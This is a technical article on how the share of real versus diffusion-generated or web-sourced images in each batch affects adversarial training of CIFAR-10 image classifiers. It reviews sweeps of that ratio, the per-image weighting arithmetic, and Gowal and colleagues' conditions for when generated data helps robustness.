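# The ratio of real to diffusion-generated images in adversarial training batches

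## What the ratio is and how a mixed batch is built

In the adversarial training of image classifiers, the real fraction (written α) is the share of each training batch that comes from the original dataset when a generative model supplies the rest. Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool. At every step, an attack alters the training images within a small limit to make the classifier err, and the classifier then learns from the altered images. This takes many more images than ordinary training, and the standard datasets are small. CIFAR-10, which most of the experiments use, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Since 2021, the strongest recipes for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and SVHN (a dataset of house numbers) have therefore added a million or more images from a diffusion model, a neural network that makes images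 by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

A batch is the group of images, usually 512 to 2,048 in this work, that the classifier processes before each adjustment of its weights. When the training data mixes real and generated images, researchers have to choose what fraction of each batch is real. On CIFAR-10 they usually choose 30% with a million generated images and 20% with more. They found these values by training the same classifier at several fractions and keeping the one that did best. Most of the batch is therefore synthetic, although the test consists of real images. Real images still make up a far larger share of the batch than of the whole training pool, where their share is about 5% in one case and roughly 0.1% in another.

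### Attacks, adversarial training and TRADES

An adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is another valid image, at most a distance ε from x, that the classifier assigns to a different class. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives this definition without specifying how to measure distance. Here distance means the largest change to any single pixel value. Unless stated otherwise, ε is 8/255, so each red, green or blue value in a pixel can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

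Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast training against such examples as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, y for the correct label and δ for a change to the image within the limit. L is the loss, a number that is large when the classifier's answer is wrong or unsure. The inner part is a search for the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even with that change.

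Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within the limit and computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. It moves each value a small step in that direction, pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, take ten steps of 2/255 each, enough to cross the permitted range from one end to the other. The attack runs on every batch before the weights are updated. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, estimate that this takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training, which limits how many fractions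 of real images researchers can try and how often they can repeat a run.

The 2021 and 2023 recipes for CIFAR and SVHN use a variant of this objective called TRADES. It comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts: images it gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

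CE(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

CE is the cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the attack turns x into x′. β is the weight on the KL term, which Wang and colleagues set to 5 on CIFAR-10.

The label y appears only in the first term, which helps when the labels are machine-made. A wrong label on a generated image affects the classification term, but not the term that keeps predictions steady around the image. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) had made the same point about unlabeled photographs in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, where a classifier learns to be stable around an image without needing its correct label.

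### How researchers score the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. Wang and colleagues trained two Wide ResNet classifiers, WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters and WRN-70-16 with 267 million. With a million generated images, the smaller one reached 91.12% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy. The split by Zhang and colleagues divides its 36.65% error under attack into the 8.88% of test images it gets wrong even without an attack and the 27.77% it gets wrong only when attacked.

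A weak attack misses some adversarial examples and so overstates a classifier's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein attributed part of this problem to PGD's fixed step size and the loss it usually maximizes. They built AutoAttack, which combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the classifier, up to 5,000 times. None of the four attacks needs tuning for a new classifier, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, it cut the reported robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%.

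The 2021 papers report a similar test, AA+MT, which runs two self-adjusting PGD attacks and then a third attack that targets the wrong classes one at a time. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) scored seven CIFAR-10 classifiers with both tests, and the two scores never differed by more than 0.13 points. The 2021 and 2023 figures for CIFAR-10 are therefore reasonably comparable.

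Random variation between training runs complicates comparisons more than the choice of attack does. Wang and colleagues trained one configuration five times and found a spread of ±0.12 points in robust accuracy, while Gowal and colleagues trained ten classifiers without generated images and found ±0.39. Some differences between neighbouring real fractions are no larger than these spreads, and because training takes so much compute, most runs in this literature were repeated once or not at all.

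### From a generator to a mixed batch

Gowal and colleagues first train a generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on only the original training images. They then draw images from the generator and label them with the ordinary classifier. Finally, they train the robust classifier on the real and generated images together. Because the generator learns from the same 50,000 images as the classifiers, any gain in robustness comes from making better use of those images.

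Gowal and colleagues generate the images once, before training, and store them, because this is more efficient than drawing fresh images throughout training. The generated set is therefore finite, and the experimenter chooses its size.

Generated images are labelled in one of two ways. The diffusion model behind the 2021 recipes, DDPM (2020), doesn't take a class as an input, so a separately trained ordinary classifier assigns each image a label, called a pseudo-label. The classifier that Gowal and colleagues used labels 95.68% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and they drew samples until they had 100,000 for each class. Wang and colleagues use a newer model, EDM (2022), in a version that does take the class as an input, so an image generated with the input "frog" is labelled "frog".

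Wang and colleagues still use an ordinary classifier, but as a filter. For their set of one million CIFAR-10 images, they generate five million, score each with the classifier, and keep the top-scoring 20% in each class. For larger sets, they keep every image they generate. Their one-million and five-million sets therefore differ in selection as well as size, and selection could partly explain why the best real fraction differs between them.

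The training objective for the mixture, again from Gowal and colleagues, is

α · (loss on real images) + (1 − α) · (loss on generated images)

where each loss is an average over its own set. Both are adversarial losses: the attack alters the generated images too, under the same limit. Real images keep their original labels and generated ones carry the labels from the second step. At α = 1 the second part vanishes and what remains is plain adversarial training on the original dataset. At α = 0 the robust classifier trains on generated images alone.

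Each batch is filled in the same proportion. At α = 0.3, a batch of 1,024 holds about 307 real images and 717 generated ones. Gowal and colleagues also describe the mixture as a single merged distribution. To sample from it, draw a random number between 0 and 1, then take a random real image if the number is at most α and a generated image otherwise. This gives the right share on average, while a fixed count gives it in every batch. Gowal and colleagues expect the best α to lie between 0 and 1 because real images are more realistic and generated ones add more novelty.

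α is the fraction of images in a batch that are real, although published papers mostly call it the "original-to-generated ratio", which sounds like the number of real images divided by the number of generated ones. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that 0.3 means 3 original images for every 7 generated; dividing 3 by 7 would give 0.43. On their scale, a ratio of 1 means real images only, not equal numbers of real and generated images. A reader who took 0.3 for a quotient would build batches with 3 real images for every 10 generated, which makes α 0.23. That falls between 0.2 and 0.3, the two values that the later experiments were meant to distinguish.

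### How much each image counts

An epoch is usually one pass through the training set. Adding a million generated images to 50,000 real ones would make each pass 21 times as long, so a comparison with ordinary adversarial training would partly reflect the longer training time. Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the epoch at 50,000 images however many they have generated. Gowal and colleagues achieve the same by counting in "CIFAR-10-equivalent epochs". Training for 400 of these in batches of 1,024 takes about 19,000 weight updates, whatever the size of the generated set.

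At α = 0.3, an epoch contains 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. Over 400 epochs, training uses real images 6 million times, so each of the 50,000 appears 120 times. It uses generated images 14 million times, so each of the million appears about 14 times. A real image therefore has about 8.6 times as much weight in training as a generated one.

With n real images and m generated ones, the general form is

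relative weight of a real image = (α / n) ÷ ((1 − α) / m) = α·m / ((1 − α)·n)

The number of epochs cancels out, so longer training shows the classifier every image more often without changing the balance between real and generated images. For five million generated images at α = 0.2, the formula gives 0.25 × 100, or 25. The table applies the same arithmetic to settings that Wang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Its last column gives n / (n + m), the α that would result from pooling all the images and drawing at random.

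| Generated images | α | Epochs | Times each real image comes up | Times each generated image comes up | Relative weight of a real image | α if drawn in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.3 | 400 | 120 | 14 | 8.6 | 0.048 |
| 5 million | 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 3.2 | 25 | 0.010 |
| 20 million | 0.2 | 2,400 | 480 | 4.8 | 100 | 0.0025 |
| 50 million | 0.2 | 1,600 | 320 | 1.3 | 250 | 0.001 |

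(The counts are averages, and they take the 50,000 at face value. Wang and colleagues hold back 1,024 of the training images to decide when to stop, which would lift the 8.6 to about 8.8.)

Compared with the last column, the chosen fractions oversample real data heavily. A batch of 1,024 drawn in proportion to the pool would contain about 49 real images if the pool held a million generated ones, and about one if it held fifty million. The settings in use include 307 and 205 real images, respectively. The best recipes train mostly on synthetic images, but they give each real image far more weight than each synthetic one. This difference increases as the generated set grows, because α falls only from 0.3 to 0.2 between the first row and the last, while the relative weight rises almost thirtyfold.

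One can also apply this weighting in the loss instead of the batch. Carmon and colleagues add the robust loss over the labeled images to w times the robust loss over the extra ones. The weight w lets the labeled images count for more, which may help when the extra images come from a somewhat different distribution or have less accurate labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a corresponding TRADES objective that weights each real image by (1 − λ)/n and each added one by λ/m, so λ = 1 − α. In Carmon's terms, α = 0.3 with a million generated images gives w ≈ 0.12, and α = 0.2 with fifty million gives w = 0.004.

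On average over many batches, the two methods push the classifier's weights in the same direction, but their effects would differ considerably from one batch to the next. With fifty million generated images, a batch drawn in proportion would hold about one real image, and that image would have to count 250 times as much as each generated one. Some batches would hold no real images. Filling a fixed share of every batch with real images gives the same balance without this variation.

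An image's influence on the classifier depends on more than how often it appears. The 120 appearances of a real image differ slightly, because random cropping and flipping change the image each time and the attack starts from a new random point. An image that the classifier already handles well, even under attack, produces a small loss and hardly changes the weights. The factor of 8.6 only measures how often images appear in training, and the difference in their effect on the finished classifier could be smaller.

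### Two settings that move independently

The length of an epoch does not depend on the number of generated images, so a researcher can set that number and α separately. With α fixed, adding generated images makes each of them repeat less often, while each real image in the example still appears 120 times. The time per epoch stays the same, but sampling takes longer. On four A100 processors, Wang and colleagues took about eleven hours to sample five million EDM images and about three and a half minutes to train WRN-28-10 for one epoch.

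A batch has a fixed number of places, so each added real image replaces a generated one. If the number of generated images available stays the same, changing α therefore changes how often each image of either kind appears in training. With a million generated images and 400 epochs, lowering α from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts the appearances of each real image by a third, from 120 to 80, but raises those of each generated image only from 14 to 16. At the low values of α common in the recipes, changing α mostly changes how often the real images are repeated.

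This independence also has a limit when the generated set is large. A run of 400 epochs at α = 0.3 can use at most 14 million different generated images. Wang and colleagues tested sets of up to 50 million in runs of that length, so at least 72% of the largest set never reached the classifier. Larger sets show their full benefit only in longer runs. Wang and colleagues trained their strongest CIFAR-10 classifier, a WRN-70-16 with 50 million generated images, for 2,000 epochs, so each generated image appeared 1.6 times on average and each real one 400 times.

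## Unlabeled web photographs, 2019–2020: from half real to three in ten

The usual real fraction of 0.3 predates diffusion images in adversarial training. It comes from experiments in 2019 and 2020 that added web photographs to CIFAR-10. Those photographs were also real, so for these experiments α is the fraction of each batch drawn from the original training set.

The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection whose creators had typed some 75,000 words into image search engines and shrunk the results to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a small part of this collection, sorted by hand into ten classes, so the rest was an obvious source of more training images. But most of the remaining pictures show nothing from the ten classes, and the search word is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Anyone using the photographs had to pick out the relevant ones, label them by machine and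 decide how much to trust them.

### Carmon's half-and-half batches

Carmon and colleagues picked their photographs with a classifier that sorted images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes or "none of these". They removed near-copies of the test images, then kept the 50,000 photographs in each class that the classifier was most confident about, for a total of 500,000, ten times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. Many of the photographs classified as frogs or deer show neither animal, and Carmon and colleagues guessed that 90–95% of the set was relevant.

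Their training method, robust self-training, has the same steps as the later recipes that use generated images. An ordinary classifier, which labeled 96.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, gave each photograph a pseudo-label. A new classifier then trained on the photographs and the CIFAR-10 training images with the TRADES loss.

Each batch held 128 original images and 128 photographs, so α was 0.5. Over the 39,000 weight updates of a run, each original image came up about 100 times and each photograph about 10 times, so a photograph counted a tenth as much as an original image.

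The resulting WRN-28-10 reached 62.5% robust accuracy under a PGD attack that Carmon and colleagues had tuned against it, and 89.7% clean accuracy. The best published TRADES classifier without extra data had 55.4% and 84.9%. (AutoAttack later lowered the 62.5% to 59.53%.)

Carmon and colleagues did not report results for other values of α with this method. They did vary the weight of the photographs in an alternative method that used no pseudo-labels, and saw no noticeable improvement. Their treatment of SVHN suggests that they chose equal halves because they had doubts about the photographs. SVHN comes with about 531,000 extra training images besides its 73,000 core ones. Carmon and colleagues replaced the labels on the extra images with pseudo-labels. All these images were relevant, so the team drew every batch from a single pool, which makes α about 0.12. Robust accuracy at the smaller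 limit of 4/255 rose from 75.3% to 86.0%. With the true labels it was 86.4%, only 0.4 points higher.

### Uesato's batches: one-ninth original, half the weight

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently took photographs from the same collection in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*. Each batch had 512 original images and 4,096 photographs, so α was 0.11 by count. But they averaged the loss within each group before adding the two averages, so each group had half the influence on the classifier, and α by weight was 0.5, the same as Carmon's. With the 200,000 photographs that worked best for them, an original image counted four times as much as a photograph.

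Uesato and colleagues gave the photographs less weight because they suspected that distribution shift, the systematic difference between the photographs and CIFAR-10 images, was harmful. They thought wrong labels mattered little. Two of their experiments support this.

In the experiment on labels, training the ordinary classifier on fewer images made its pseudo-labels progressively worse. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% of the labels wrong, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without the extra images.

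The experiment on distribution shift started from only 4,000 labeled images, which gave about 32.5% robust accuracy on their own. Adding 32,000 further CIFAR-10 images with the labels removed raised this to 54.1%, while adding 32,000 web photographs raised it to 48.6%. The photographs thus gave about three quarters of the benefit of images from the right distribution. (These scores come from a weaker attack than AutoAttack and are useful only for comparison with each other.)

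When the extra images came from CIFAR-10 itself, Uesato and colleagues filled batches in proportion to the size of each set, much as Carmon and colleagues did on SVHN. Both groups therefore weighted all images equally when the extra ones came from the same dataset, but limited web photographs to half of the total. Neither group published a comparison of different shares to justify that limit.

The number of photographs also mattered. Under a strong attack, a classifier of intermediate size reached 52.64% with 100,000 photographs, 53.35% with 200,000 and only 48.99% with 500,000. Uesato and colleagues blamed the drop on the many irrelevant images in the largest set. Carmon's set was just as large and helped a lot, so the selection method probably made the difference. Uesato and colleagues considered only photographs whose search word matched a class, which left so few candidates for some classes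 that they had to fill the largest set with duplicates.

### The sweep of 2020

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) measured how much the half-and-half mix hurt performance in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Gowal also led the 2021 paper on generated images. They trained more than 150 robust classifiers, mostly changing one setting at a time from a fixed baseline, and one of these settings was the ratio of original images to web photographs in each batch.

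The baseline was a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 and Carmon's 500,000 photographs, with Carmon's pseudo-labels. Training took 19,500 weight updates on batches of 1,024 images, half of them from CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues then tried nine mixes, ranging from 90% CIFAR-10 images to 10%. For each mix they trained two classifiers, kept the one that did better under attack on 1,024 held-out images, and scored it on the full test set with AA+MT. The table gives the results, with the classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone in the last row.

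| Original images : photographs | α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:9 | 0.1 | 90.57% | 58.06% |
| 2:8 | 0.2 | 90.69% | 59.13% |
| 3:7 | 0.3 | 90.99% | 59.36% |
| 4:6 | 0.4 | 91.06% | 59.04% |
| 5:5 | 0.5 | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 6:4 | 0.6 | 90.85% | 57.19% |
| 7:3 | 0.7 | 90.37% | 56.58% |
| 8:2 | 0.8 | 86.74% | 53.27% |
| 9:1 | 0.9 | 88.60% | 51.79% |
| 10:0 | 1.0 | 84.85% | 50.80% |

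The best mix was 3:7, which gained 0.95 points over equal halves. This gain is probably not noise, since ten runs at 5:5 had a spread of only ±0.25 points. The score for every mix other than 5:5 is the better of two runs, which inflates it slightly, but this is unlikely to add more than a tenth or two of a point.

The evidence for 0.3 over its neighbours is much weaker. The scores at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 lie within 0.32 points of each other, and a repeat of the sweep could easily reorder them. The sweep supports a range of about 0.2 to 0.4, and 0.3 is a sensible choice because it is the midpoint.

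Outside this range, too many original images lower robust accuracy more than too few do. At α = 0.1, where each original image counts only slightly more than each photograph, robust accuracy is 1.30 points below the peak. At 0.7 it is 2.78 points below. The sharpest drop, 3.31 points, comes between 0.7 and 0.8. At 0.9, where one image in ten is a photograph, robust accuracy is 7.57 points below the peak and only 0.99 points higher than without any photographs.

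Gowal and colleagues trained the classifier in the row without photographs differently from the others, in batches of 128 and for four times as many updates. This makes little difference to the comparison, because a classifier trained without photographs in batches of 1,024 scored 50.60%.

Clean accuracy varies too little to help much in choosing α. It stays between 90.37% and 91.06% for α from 0.1 to 0.7 and is highest at 0.4. The sweep also doesn't show whether the original images are needed, because it has no run with web photographs alone.

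Gowal and colleagues repeated the sweep with a million photographs that they had picked with their own classifier. The best mix was again 3:7, and it beat an equal mix by a larger margin, 1.32 points. Doubling the number of added images did not change the best α, at least on a grid with steps of 0.1.

This result also affects how to read their comparison of 500,000 and a million of their own photographs. In evenly split batches, the larger set had lowered robust accuracy from 59.12% to 58.89%, which they took as a sign that its less relevant images did harm. A gain of 1.32 points would lift the larger set to about 60.2%, but they did not report a sweep for their own 500,000, so it is unclear whether the larger set would still trail the smaller one at 3:7.

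The choice of photographs mattered nearly as much as the mixing ratio. With batches split evenly, training on their own 500,000 photographs produced a classifier 0.71 points more robust than training on Carmon's 500,000, although both sets were selected from the same collection by almost the same procedure.

### Why photographs could fill most of the batch

Gowal and colleagues concluded that Carmon's photographs were well aligned with CIFAR-10, so the classifier gained from seeing them more often. Carmon's own tests support this. Carmon's team replaced part of the 500,000 selected photographs with random pictures from the collection and trained a smaller classifier on each version. The classifier was about as robust with 80% of the selected photographs left as with all of them, but the benefit almost disappeared when none were left.

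Their theory, like the experiment, suggests that a few irrelevant pictures do little damage, though it models a problem far simpler than image classification. Each of two classes is a cloud of points around its own centre, and the classifier has to estimate where the centres lie. Irrelevant points add noise to the estimate without adding information. If only a fraction r of the added points is relevant, the total number needed for a robust classifier grows in proportion to 1/r². Compared with using only relevant points, that is four times as many at r = 0.5, but only 11–23% more at 0.90–0.95, Carmon's guess for the photographs.

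Wrong labels don't seem to have been much of an obstacle either. To make them less harmful, Gowal and colleagues spread part of each photograph's label over the other classes, a technique called label smoothing. None of the five strengths they tried improved robust accuracy.

The optimum can therefore fall below one half without a generative model. The added images in this sweep were photographs, with errors in selection and labeling, and the best batches still contained more of them than of the carefully labeled originals. When a later experiment with generated images also finds its best α at 0.3, we can infer little about the generator from that value alone. It could reflect how much a small dataset gains from a large supply of similar images.

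### How 0.3 became the default for generated images

Gowal and colleagues used the 3:7 mix for their strongest classifiers, along with TRADES, a running average of the classifier's weights and a smoother activation function. With these changes, a WRN-28-10 reached 62.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 59.53% for Carmon's classifier of the same size. A WRN-70-16 reached 65.88%. Because they made the changes together, these figures do not show how much the mix contributed.

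The sweep clearly used plain adversarial training, in Mądry's form, because its score with an equal mix matches Gowal and colleagues' baseline for that method, while TRADES scored 59.45% with the same mix. Plain adversarial training uses the label in its only term, so wrong pseudo-labels should hurt it more than they hurt TRADES. The best α under TRADES could therefore be lower, but Gowal and colleagues did not report a sweep that would settle this.

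In 2020 the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection because it contained offensive pictures and used slurs as category names, and its images were too numerous and too small to check by hand. In March 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues followed Carmon's procedure but replaced the photographs with generated images. Unless they stated otherwise, they set α to 0.3 for both kinds of added image, in batches of 1,024. One exception was their comparison of generators, where they tuned α for each one.

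The value was not guaranteed to carry over to generated images. The web photographs added images of frogs, ships and trucks that were not in CIFAR-10. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 learns from the same 50,000 images, and its samples can be blurred, repetitive or unlike any real object. If the generator is poor enough, the best batch might consist mostly of original images.

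## Blurred Gaussian samples: a poor generator that needs mostly real data

Gowal and colleagues (2021) tested a poor generator that makes only coloured blurs. The blurs improved robustness slightly, but only when at least half the images in each batch were real, and batches that were 80% real worked best.

### One Gaussian per class

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. For each class, Gowal and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the 5,000 training images to find the patterns that account for most of the variation between them. They kept 200 patterns, so 200 numbers describe each image, one for the amount of each pattern. They then fitted a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to these numbers by computing their average and covariance. To make a new image, they drew 200 numbers from the Gaussian, turned them back into pixels and clipped any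 value outside the valid range.

The images are blurred partly because keeping only 200 patterns removes fine detail. The Gaussian also loses the way the patterns fit together. The patterns are principal components, which are uncorrelated, so the Gaussian draws the amount of each one independently. In a photograph of a frog, however, the patterns have to combine in particular ways to form an outline. The samples have an FID of 117.62, compared with 3.15 for DDPM.

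Gowal and colleagues collected 100,000 blurred Gaussian samples for each class, one million in total, and did not filter them. They labeled the samples with the same ordinary classifier they used for their DDPM images.

Nearest-neighbour comparisons show that the blurs lie far from CIFAR-10 images. Gowal and colleagues pooled 10,000 blurs with 10,000 training and 10,000 test images and found each blur's closest match, using the features of an image-recognition network. With an ideal generator, the closest matches would fall about equally often in each of the three groups. For 99.65% of the blurs, the closest match was another blur. When each blur was matched only to test images, the 10,000 blurs covered just 12.24% of the test set, compared with 52.27% for the same number of training images.

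### A gain of 0.93 points

Gowal and colleagues then trained WRN-28-10 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with real fractions (α) ranging from 1 to 0. Every real fraction from 50% to 90% beat training on the original images alone. The best, 80%, raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%. Below 50%, the blurred samples no longer helped. They published the results as a curve and gave numbers only for the baseline and the peak.

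At α = 0.8, a batch of 1,024 holds about 819 real images and 205 blurred samples. Over 400 epochs, each real image appears 320 times and each blurred sample 4 times, a ratio of 80 to 1. For Carmon's 500,000 web photographs, at their best real fraction of 0.3, the ratio was only about 4 to 1.

The gain of 0.93 points is small enough that chance could explain it. Ten baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so the best result is about 2.4 standard deviations above their average. But it is the highest point of a sweep and, as in the 2020 sweep, each point is the better of two runs. If the blurs had no effect and the sweep had five settings between 50% and 90%, the best of five single runs would reach 55.37% about 4% of the time. If the choice between two runs always picked the better one, this would happen about 8% of the time. The gain is probably real, but its size and the ranking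 of 80% against 70% or 90% are uncertain.

The baseline may also have been trained slightly differently. Rebuffi and colleagues report the same average and spread for ten classifiers trained in batches of 512, but when they added images, they used batches of 1,024 and twice as many epochs. If the blurred samples were compared with those ten runs, some of the 0.93 points could come from the training settings. Batch size alone is unlikely to explain much of it, since a larger change in batch size moved robust accuracy by only 0.2 points in the 2020 experiments. *Doing More with Less* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) gives the same two accuracies, but it is an earlier workshop version of the same work, so it does not count as a replication.

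Gowal and colleagues compare the gain to that from weight averaging or TRADES. Other methods improve results more without a generator. For example, CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised the same baseline to 57.50% in experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues. The blurred samples matter mainly because they helped despite looking nothing like the test images.

Theoretical work on simpler models shows that extra data can either improve or reduce robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves, for data from Gaussian models, that extra data improves robustness when its distribution is similar to that of the labeled data and hurts when it is too different. *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness* finds that even a poor generator can help to some extent. In the sweep, the same blurred samples helped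 or hurt depending on their share of the batch.

### Four conditions and two propositions

To explain the result, Gowal and colleagues asked when a classifier trained on generated images would be as robust as one trained on the true distribution of images. Let X be the set of realistic images, f\*(x) the true label of image x, and g(x) the label from the ordinary classifier, here called the labeler. P(W) is the probability that a real image falls in a set W, and Q(W) is the same probability for a training image. The ideal classifier minimises the true risk, and actual training minimises a substitute:

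true risk: average over x from P of max over δ of [ f(x + δ) ≠ f\*(x) ]

substitute risk: average over x from Q of max over δ of [ f(x + δ) ≠ g(x) ]

Each bracket equals 1 if the classifier f errs and 0 otherwise, and δ ranges over the permitted changes. Gowal and colleagues also assume that no two realistic images with different labels lie within the permitted distance of each other.

They give four conditions. Which ones are needed depends on the classifier's capacity, meaning how complicated a function it can represent. Larger networks have more capacity.

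| Condition | In words | In symbols | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate labeler | The labeler gives every realistic image its true label | g(x) = f\*(x) for all x in X | Limited or unlimited |
| Matching distribution | Each kind of realistic image is as common in training as in reality | Q(W) = P(W) for every measurable W within X | Limited |
| No accidental adversarial samples | The generator never makes a slightly altered realistic image that the labeler puts in a different class | Q(W) = 0 for W = { x + δ : x in X, g(x + δ) ≠ g(x) } | Unlimited |
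| Sufficient coverage | The generator has some chance of producing images in every region of the realistic set | Q(W) > 0 for every open W within X | Unlimited |

The proposition for limited capacity requires only an accurate labeler and a matching distribution. If g agrees with f\* on every realistic image and Q agrees with P, the two risks are the same function of the classifier's weights, so the weights that minimise one also minimise the other. This holds for classifiers of any size. A small classifier cannot fit everything, so the training distribution determines which errors it avoids. If most training images are blurs, fitting them reduces its accuracy on realistic images.

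The proposition for unlimited capacity replaces the matching distribution with the two weaker conditions in the last rows of the table. Without accidental adversarial samples, no generated image close to a realistic one has a conflicting label, so a classifier of unlimited capacity can reduce the substitute risk to zero. Suppose this classifier still erred under attack in some region of realistic images. Sufficient coverage means that the generator sometimes produces images from that region, and the accurate labeler labels them correctly. The classifier would err on those too, so the substitute risk would not be zero. The true risk must therefore be zero as well. How often each kind of image appears no longer matters, because the classifier can fit all of them.

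This second argument has gaps. A classifier can be stable around two images with different labels only if they lie more than twice the permitted change apart, but the conditions rule out conflicts only at distances up to the permitted change. Two blurs far from any realistic image can also lie close together with different labels, in which case no classifier can bring the substitute risk to exactly zero. Gowal and colleagues address such blurs informally in the workshop version, arguing that for a classifier with unlimited capacity, an unrealistic image affects the accuracy on a realistic one only if the two are no further apart than the permitted change.

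### How well the conditions fit the blurs

The blurs clearly fail the matching condition, but a partial match still has some value. One measure of how closely two distributions match is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) studies learning methods that minimise the worst loss over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data. Gowal and colleagues take from this work an upper limit on the error under attack. The limit falls as the generated distribution approaches the true one.

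The limit has a simple relation to α. For a mixed batch, the distance of Q from P is at most

α · (distance of the training images from P) + (1 − α) · (distance of the generated images from P)

If the blurs lie further from P than the training images do, this sum grows as α falls. That is consistent with the loss of benefit below 50%, but it doesn't explain why 80% beats 100%. Gowal and colleagues also found the matching condition an unsatisfying explanation of why blurs help, and instead based their explanation on unlimited capacity.

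The blurred Gaussian samples probably come close to meeting the condition on accidental adversarial samples, because random sampling seldom produces such images. Even strong attacks that can only query a classifier need thousands of attempts to find one.

Strictly speaking, this generator fails the coverage condition. Its Gaussians use only 200 patterns per class, and almost every real photograph contains detail that no combination of them can reproduce. A Gaussian over all 3,072 numbers would give every region of images some probability. The real images in each batch supply some of the missing coverage, which is one reason to keep many of them when the generator is this poor.

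Better generators may not fully solve this problem. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), which studies ordinary rather than adversarial training, describes a network trained to tell synthetic images from real ones. Its accuracy was high, though below 100%, and the paper takes this as a sign that the two kinds of image occupy mostly separate regions. In another experiment, a classifier trained with correct labels on synthetic images and inverted labels on real ones did well on synthetic images and badly on real ones. Good performance on generated data therefore does not guarantee good performance on real data. The proposition for unlimited capacity depends on that guarantee, which the coverage condition is meant to provide.

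### BigGAN images as the "true" data

Nobody can check these conditions exactly on CIFAR-10, because the true distribution of its images is unknown. Gowal and colleagues therefore trained a second generator, BigGAN (2018), on the CIFAR-10 training set and treated its output as the true data. BigGAN learns to make images by competing with a network that learns to detect fakes. The blurred Gaussian samples served as the poor generator's output. The test set was 10,000 BigGAN images that the classifiers had not seen, and each test used three classifiers: ResNet-18 (the smallest), WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16.

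Gowal and colleagues varied how closely the training distribution matched a "true" one, represented by BigGAN images. They trained three classifiers of different sizes on mixtures of blurred Gaussian samples and BigGAN images, with BigGAN shares of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. As the share rose, the classifiers became more robust and the differences between them shrank. At 100%, all three had close to zero error under attack, and size made little difference.

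The BigGAN share in this test corresponds to the real fraction. Here a share of 100% worked very well, while in the CIFAR-10 sweep 80% beat 100%. The results probably differ because BigGAN can produce as many "true" images as an experimenter wants, whereas training has to repeat the CIFAR-10 images hundreds of times. Blurs can be worth including in place of repeated images, but they help much less when they replace new realistic ones.

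A companion test kept the generated images a poor match for the real data but varied how many of the ten classes they covered. Blurred Gaussian samples made up 99% of the training images throughout. The remaining 1%, about ten images in a batch of 1,024, came from BigGAN, and the test tried every number of classes from zero to ten. Robust accuracy rose with the number of classes, but much less in the smaller classifiers. With all ten classes, WRN-70-16's robust accuracy was 17.37 points higher than ResNet-18's.

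For comparison, the same two classifiers differ by 6.50 points (57.14% against 50.64%) when trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but training almost entirely on blurs seems to widen the gap considerably. The mixture with all ten classes is the same as the 1% mixture in the test of matching distributions, so raising the "real" share from 1% to 100% removes most of the small classifier's 17-point disadvantage.

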